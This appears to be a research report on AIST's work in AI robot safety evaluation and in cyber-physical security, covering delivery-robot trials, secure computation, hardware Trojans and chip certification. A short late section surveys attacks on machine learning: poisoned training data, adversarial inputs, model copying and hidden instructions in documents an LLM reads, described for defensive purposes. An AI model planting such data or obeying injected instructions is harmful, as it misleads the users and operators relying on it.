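AIST's robot safety research is based in the Trustworthy Robotics Research Group, part of the Intelligent Systems Research Institute. AIST's *Members* lists five people in the group, led by Kiyoshi Fujiwara. Four of them also belong to the Integrated Research Center for Wellbeing, a cross-field center under AIST's Research Strategy Headquarters. One of the four, Yoshihiro Nakabo, is the center's deputy director and leads J-AISI's working group on robotics. He also chairs working groups on international standards for robots and small electric transporters, according to Japan AISI's *Implementation of AI Safety Evaluation in the Robotics Field* (2026).

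Robot makers normally rely on functional safety. Engineers list the hazards, decide how far to reduce each risk, and design specific safety functions to achieve this, such as stopping the arm when someone enters its path. They must then show that each function works reliably enough.

A learned controller fits this process badly because nobody has written down everything it should do. According to Nakabo (2026), *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*, a talk on the working group's results, the problem is that the manufacturer cannot control all of an AI's behaviour and that an AI cannot take responsibility for what it does.

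Testing is unlikely to close the gap by itself. IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, has four levels, and even the second-lowest requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for a safety function in continuous use. Showing this at 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for one robot. A major update to the controller could make much of that evidence obsolete.

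The alternative is to add safeguards around the learned controller, so that safety depends less on it. The workshop participants discussed the Simplex architecture, in which AI can control the robot in normal conditions and a simpler, conventional controller takes over when the robot approaches a limit. Engineers can then focus their safety argument on the sensors, the switching rule and the simpler controller. The participants also considered robots that stop when people come near.

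A care robot that moves a patient from a bed to a wheelchair can't stop whenever a person is close, and stopping halfway could cause an injury. Oiwa listed layered safety technology for robots in direct contact with the body among the NEDO project's results, but did not describe the layers. For a care robot like this, the layers would probably have to limit force and speed and include a safe way to finish or reverse the movement.

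Even good physical protection leaves some hazards. The workshop participants gave the example of a plate that becomes dangerous when it breaks, and pointed out that a robot can complete its task and still act unsafely. They proposed that developers first decide in which situations they can make a robot safe, and build it only for those. A maker of household robots would find this difficult, because it can't rely on customers to keep children away.

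### J-AISI's robot guide and trials

J-AISI published its guide to evaluating the safety of AI robots on 23 July 2026. Nakabo's working group prepared it with companies including Kawasaki Heavy Industries, Hitachi and Panasonic. The guide starts from functional safety and also covers risks that come from the AI. These include psychological harm from inappropriate remarks and social harm when a robot steers people towards something unsafe (Nakabo 2026, *ロボティクスSWG活動報告*).

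The table shows the guide's main criteria, as Nakabo presented them in May.

| Part of the system | Criterion | What evaluators check, for example |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Privacy | How little personal information the system collects and how it stores data |
| AI | Explainability | Whether logs make it possible to explain a decision |
| Robot | Movement | Acceleration, stopping position and avoidance |
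| Robot | Stability | Whether the robot moves, grips and stops steadily |
| AI and robot together | Recognition and judgement | Whether it understands the situation and what people want |
| AI and robot together | Interaction | Whether it asks questions to confirm what people mean |
| AI and robot together | Human involvement | When people step in and who has the authority to do so |

The working group tested its criteria in two trials. In one, a robot took an order, collected a drink from a café and delivered it to a meeting room. Evaluators watched normal runs and exceptions, then recorded the risks they saw. They found the criteria weak in three areas: unusual situations and remote support, changes in the surroundings, and people's reactions. Examples included a delivery that interrupts the wrong meeting, a collision caused by an outdated map and a person who falls after being startled.

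The group also used the café robot to try a method that separates risks into three levels. To deal with wrong answers from the robot, designers first review the specification and run automated tests. The operator then tests situations specific to the café, such as a new menu, and gives staff a way to take over orders. For the risks that remain, staff double-check important details such as allergies. The method assigns each measure to someone, but the last level depends on busy café staff noticing the AI's mistakes. The group used ChatGPT for part of the analysis, which cut about half a day's work to a few minutes, and people checked the output.

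The other trial used two small delivery robots, AIST's "hacobie" and Panasonic's "Hakobo", near a station in Tokyo. The route ran indoors and through a partly covered area that the group treated as a public road. When a traffic cone blocked the way, hacobie drove around it by itself, while Hakobo stopped and alerted a remote operator, who steered it past. Nakabo reported no particular difference between the two and no sense that anything was wrong. The trial shows that both approaches can work in a simple case, but Nakabo didn't say how many runs there were, so the failure rate can't be estimated. Harder cases, such as a gap in a crowd that the robot might not fit through, would test the operator's judgement as well as the robot's navigation.

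METI's January 2026 plan requires AIST to test four AI products or services by March 2027, two that support daily life and two involving collaborative robots, which work alongside people. Nakabo's group also plans to run delivery robots on public roads for longer, to find risks that a short trial would miss. If the group records operating hours, conditions and interventions as well as failures, other researchers will be able to estimate how often the robots fail.

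## Security research on AI, data and hardware

CPSEC studies how to protect systems from attackers, whereas robot safety engineers plan mainly for faults and mistakes. Attackers search for situations in which a system fails, so even a thousand successful trials offer little assurance against them. CPSEC works mostly on the data, chips and devices that AI depends on, and less often on AI models.

### Where attacks happen

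In a talk in November 2024, AIST's Tsutomu Matsumoto, CPSEC's director until 2025, divided the threats into three kinds. They include attacks that start on the digital side, such as getting into a car's internal network through its diagnostic port and sending false messages to the car's control units. They also include attacks that start on the physical side, such as firing a laser at a chip to make it skip an instruction. An attack that starts on either side can cause harm on the other.

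The third kind of attack breaks the link between a physical thing and its digital counterpart. A counterfeit part might carry a copy of a genuine part's ID, so the records are correct but describe a different object. Sensors are also part of this link. If an attacker makes a vehicle's sensor measure the wrong distance, the vehicle can hit an obstacle even though its software works correctly.

CPSEC has five research groups. The table summarises their work from AIST's *Research Group Introduction* and adds how each one relates to AI.

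| Group | Main work | Relation to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Cryptography | Computing on encrypted data, and checking the security of encryption already in use | Protects data that AI learns from or processes |
| Autonomous System Security | Joint protection of information systems, sensors, robots and AI-based control | Direct |
| Hardware Security | Malicious circuits, counterfeit-resistant devices and attacks on chips | Protects the chips AI runs on |
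| Secure Platform | Tools for designing in security, and keeping small computers working despite electromagnetic noise | Protects devices that may contain AI |
| Security Assurance Scheme | Security requirements, ways to test for weaknesses, and certification | Sets requirements for components of AI systems |

Only the Autonomous System Security group's description mentions AI. The others would do much the same work if the devices contained conventional software.

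### Proof: computing on hidden data

Secure computation lets several parties calculate with data that none of them sees. Goichiro Hanaoka, a cryptographer at AIST's CPSEC, defines it as processing data while keeping both the inputs and outputs hidden. Hospitals could use it to calculate a joint statistic without showing each other their patients' records.

In AIST's design, users split their data into shares and send them to separately managed servers. For example, two servers might need to multiply x = 3 by y = 4. Each server holds one share of x and one share of y, and the two shares of each number add up to that number. A separate source gives the servers shares of two random numbers, a = 2 and b = 5, and of their product, c = 10. These random numbers are "correlated" because c depends on a and b.

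| Number | Server 1's share | Server 2's share | Total (neither server sees it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| y | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| a | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| c = ab | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x. Server 1 gets 2 and server 2 gets −1. They exchange these results and add them, which reveals that x − a = 1. They do the same with y and b and find that y − b = −1. So x is a + 1 and y is b − 1, and

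xy = (a + 1)(b − 1) = c + 1·b + (−1)·a + 1·(−1) = 10 + 5 − 2 − 1 = 12

Each server computes this sum on its own shares, and only server 1 includes the last term. Server 1 gets 3 + 1 − 6 − 1 = −3, and server 2 gets 7 + 4 + 4 = 15. Whoever is entitled to the answer adds the two results and gets 12.

The servers have revealed only that x is one more than a and y is one less than b. Because a and b are still secret, these differences give no information about x or y. For this to hold exactly, real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, like hours on a clock, so that every difference is equally likely whatever the secret values are.

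The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The two servers do not pool their shares. If they did, they could read everything.
- The source of a, b and c is honest and leaks nothing. AIST's design uses tamper-resistant hardware for this.
- Nobody uses the same random numbers twice. If the servers used a = 2 again for another secret, the two revealed differences would show how far apart the secrets are.
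- Both servers follow the procedure. In this simple version, a server that changes its share changes the answer without anyone noticing. More elaborate versions add checks.

Even if all of these hold, the answer may reveal a secret. Someone who supplied x = 3 and receives 12 knows that y is 4.

Neural networks consist largely of multiplications and additions, so servers can in principle run one on hidden data. Other steps, such as finding the larger of two numbers, need their own procedures, and the constant exchanges between servers take time. Hiding the training data also makes errors and sabotage harder to find, because nobody can look through it.

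CPSEC has a strong record in this field and has started to help potential users as well as publish theory. It contributed to a guideline on using data with secure computation and to a collection of use cases, whose second edition came out in March 2026.

### Physical testing: malicious functions in chips

A mathematically secure method can still fail on a real chip. Matsumoto's talk included a 2008 attack on a type of security chip found in ordinary PCs. The chip created its secret key internally and never sent it out unencrypted, but its power consumption revealed that it was testing candidate prime numbers one after another. The researchers guessed that it moved through the candidates in regular steps, which let them work out the two secret primes behind its 2,048-bit public key.

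CPSEC's largest documented hardware project deals with hardware Trojans, which AIST defines as malicious circuits that someone secretly puts into a chip or circuit board. The project runs from 2023 to 2028 under a government programme for technologies important to economic security. AIST leads it, working with the University of Tokyo, Kobe University, the materials company Lintec and the company SCU. The six subcontractors include Mitsubishi Electric and Sony Semiconductor Solutions.

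The project follows a chip from design through manufacture and software installation to use in a finished device. It does not address malicious functions written into the specification, and it only partly covers the packaging stage, according to AIST's June 2025 progress report.

The researchers use formal verification at the design stage. They convert the specification and the circuit into graphs of a standard form, in which each function has only one possible graph. If the graphs match, the circuit meets the specification for every input. This is much stronger evidence than a test, but it covers only the design, not the manufactured chip. The team completed the first version of its tool in May 2025. It was still evaluating a more compact type of graph to make the method practical for AES, a standard encryption method.

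To check manufactured chips, the researchers remove the layers one by one, photograph them with an electron microscope, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design. This destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only samples. The team extracted design data from a commercial chip and built a test chip containing known Trojans. It also developed a faster screening method that uses optical microscope images.

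Checking finished devices for tampering was harder. The team first compared a device's electrical measurements with those of a device known to be good, but this was unreliable because measurements also varied between genuine devices and between test conditions. They then switched to machine learning to separate tampering from normal variation. This may work better, but like other trained models, the detector may miss kinds of tampering absent from its training data.

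Deep learning also helps attackers. A neural network can find an encryption key from measurements of a chip's power use, with less expert analysis than older methods need, and can sometimes learn to get around the chip's defences. The team collected 306 papers on such attacks and is studying how tools that explain a network's decisions could show designers where a chip leaks information.

Another part of the project protects the link between a chip and its record. An ordinary ID number is easy to copy, so the researchers give each chip a random physical pattern, either in ink on its protective tape or as nanometre-scale bumps on silicon. A reading device compares the pattern with a signed record. AIST reports having shown that the technique can tell 100 million items apart. The work also led to a Japanese industrial standard in November 2024 for checking that such systems work properly.

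NEDO's evaluators graded the project A overall in its 2025 interim evaluation. They praised its many academic results and asked for industrial results and wider use in the project's second half. By May 2025 the team had given 57 talks, published two papers and recorded seven patents or similar rights.

The grade is evidence of good progress, but not of how well the methods find Trojans. NEDO's *2025年度中間評価委員会 議事次第* (2025), the agenda of the evaluation meeting, allowed 50 minutes for the project, enough to review a plan but not to test a detector. AIST's progress report gives neither the detection rates nor the false alarm rates that a chip buyer would need. A buyer would also want to know how the methods perform on Trojans that other people designed.

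### Certification: what a protection profile covers

Most buyers can't take chips apart, so they rely on certificates. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security, a protection profile sets out the security requirements for a type of product. As Yoshida (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Security*, the manufacturer writes a document showing how its product meets these requirements. An independent laboratory evaluates the product, and a public body (IPA in Japan) certifies the result.

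AIST sponsored a protection profile for cheap microcontrollers, the small computers inside devices such as sensors and surveillance cameras. The profile covers microcontrollers with a "secure cryptographic unit", a protected part of the chip that handles encryption. IPA certified the profile on 30 September 2022, according to IPA's *Protection Profile for Single Chip Microcontroller equipped with a secure cryptographic unit* (2022).

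AIST's profile requires the chip to protect the correct working of the unit's services and the secrecy and integrity of users' data. An evaluator reads the chip's design documents, tests its security functions and checks how the manufacturer deals with reported flaws. The evaluator then looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The profile covers attacks such as laser-style interference, leaks through power consumption, and misuse of the chip's test functions.

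Evaluators score an attack by what it requires, including time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. On the European scale for smart cards, a product resists "Basic" attackers if the easiest successful attack scores 16 to 20 points, and "High" attackers if it scores 31 or more. Smart card chips normally have to reach the High level because they protect money and personal information, but AIST's profile requires only Basic.

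Yoshida, who leads a CPSEC group, defends the lower level on grounds of cost. The devices are cheap, the profile assumes they hold nothing of great value, and Yoshida describes the expected attacker as "a pleasant criminal showing off his technology". This argument is reasonable for an office thermometer but less convincing for a surveillance camera, which may interest burglars, or for a sensor whose readings control a machine. The value of a sensor's data depends on how it is used, which the chip's manufacturer may not know.

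The evaluation was also not fully independent, because ECSEC Laboratory evaluated the profile and is listed as a direct contributor to it. Still, version 1.20 corrected points that the evaluators had raised.

IPA (2022) warns in its certification report that the certificate applies to the profile and does not guarantee any individual product. A manufacturer has to get its own chip evaluated. Even then, the certificate for a chip in an AI camera would cover the chip's keys and stored data, but not how accurately the camera recognizes people.

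Researchers on the chip project are extending this work by writing minimum requirements for low-powered chips and for the step in which a manufacturer installs software. AIST aims to get third-party certification in both areas.

### Attacks on machine learning itself

A certified chip will still run a sabotaged model. Attackers can plant misleading examples in a model's training data, or change an input slightly so that the model produces a wrong output. They can also query a model repeatedly to copy it or to learn about the people in its training data.

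*Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems* (Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) surveys this field. It classifies the damage that attacks cause and lists what needs protection and who has a stake in it. It also matches vulnerabilities, and defences drawn from recent research, to each part of the system, from development to operation. A developer can therefore start from the training data or the model and look up what could go wrong with it.

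The survey summarises other people's results, so it can't show how well a defence works in a particular product. It also dates from January 2023, before most research on attacks against products built on large language models, such as hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. Kawamoto presented it together with AIST's quality guideline, according to *A Taxonomy of Security Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of AI Systems*, the abstract of a talk at LIX, a French computer science laboratory. Kawamoto and co-author Oiwa now work at IPRI, so the survey is not good evidence of what CPSEC does today.

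CPSEC's own work on models is harder to find. The clearest example is Isobe's search for harmful changes to a model's weights, which resembles what an attacker would do but was meant to test stability. CPSEC's share of the NEDO AI safety project is unclear from AIST's project outline.

The Autonomous System Security group could change this, but it was founded in April 2026 and is too new to judge by its results. Its joint approach would suit a delivery robot, where a false sensor reading, a stolen password or deceptive input to its AI model could each cause a collision.

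AI models have been a small part of CPSEC's published work. AIST's news list for CPSEC has 47 entries from November 2018 to May 2026, and four are about AI quality or safety. Most of the rest are about cryptography, hardware, standards and prizes. AIST's *Achievements*, a list of CPSEC's white papers, standards and software, includes nothing specifically about AI models.

These lists are incomplete. For example, the news list omits the multimodal guideline of March 2026, which CPSEC issued jointly with IPRI and AIRC. But a few missing entries would not explain a gap this large. CPSEC had more than 100 people in late 2024, and its main strengths were in other areas. Matsumoto's talk also shows that part of CPSEC had moved to DigiARC, and much of CPSEC's AI work may have gone there.

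The multimodal guideline leaves security to its next edition, perhaps because of the project's eleven-month schedule. A lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason, since three of the survey's four authors, Kawamoto, Oiwa and Koichi Konishi, were on the guideline's task force.
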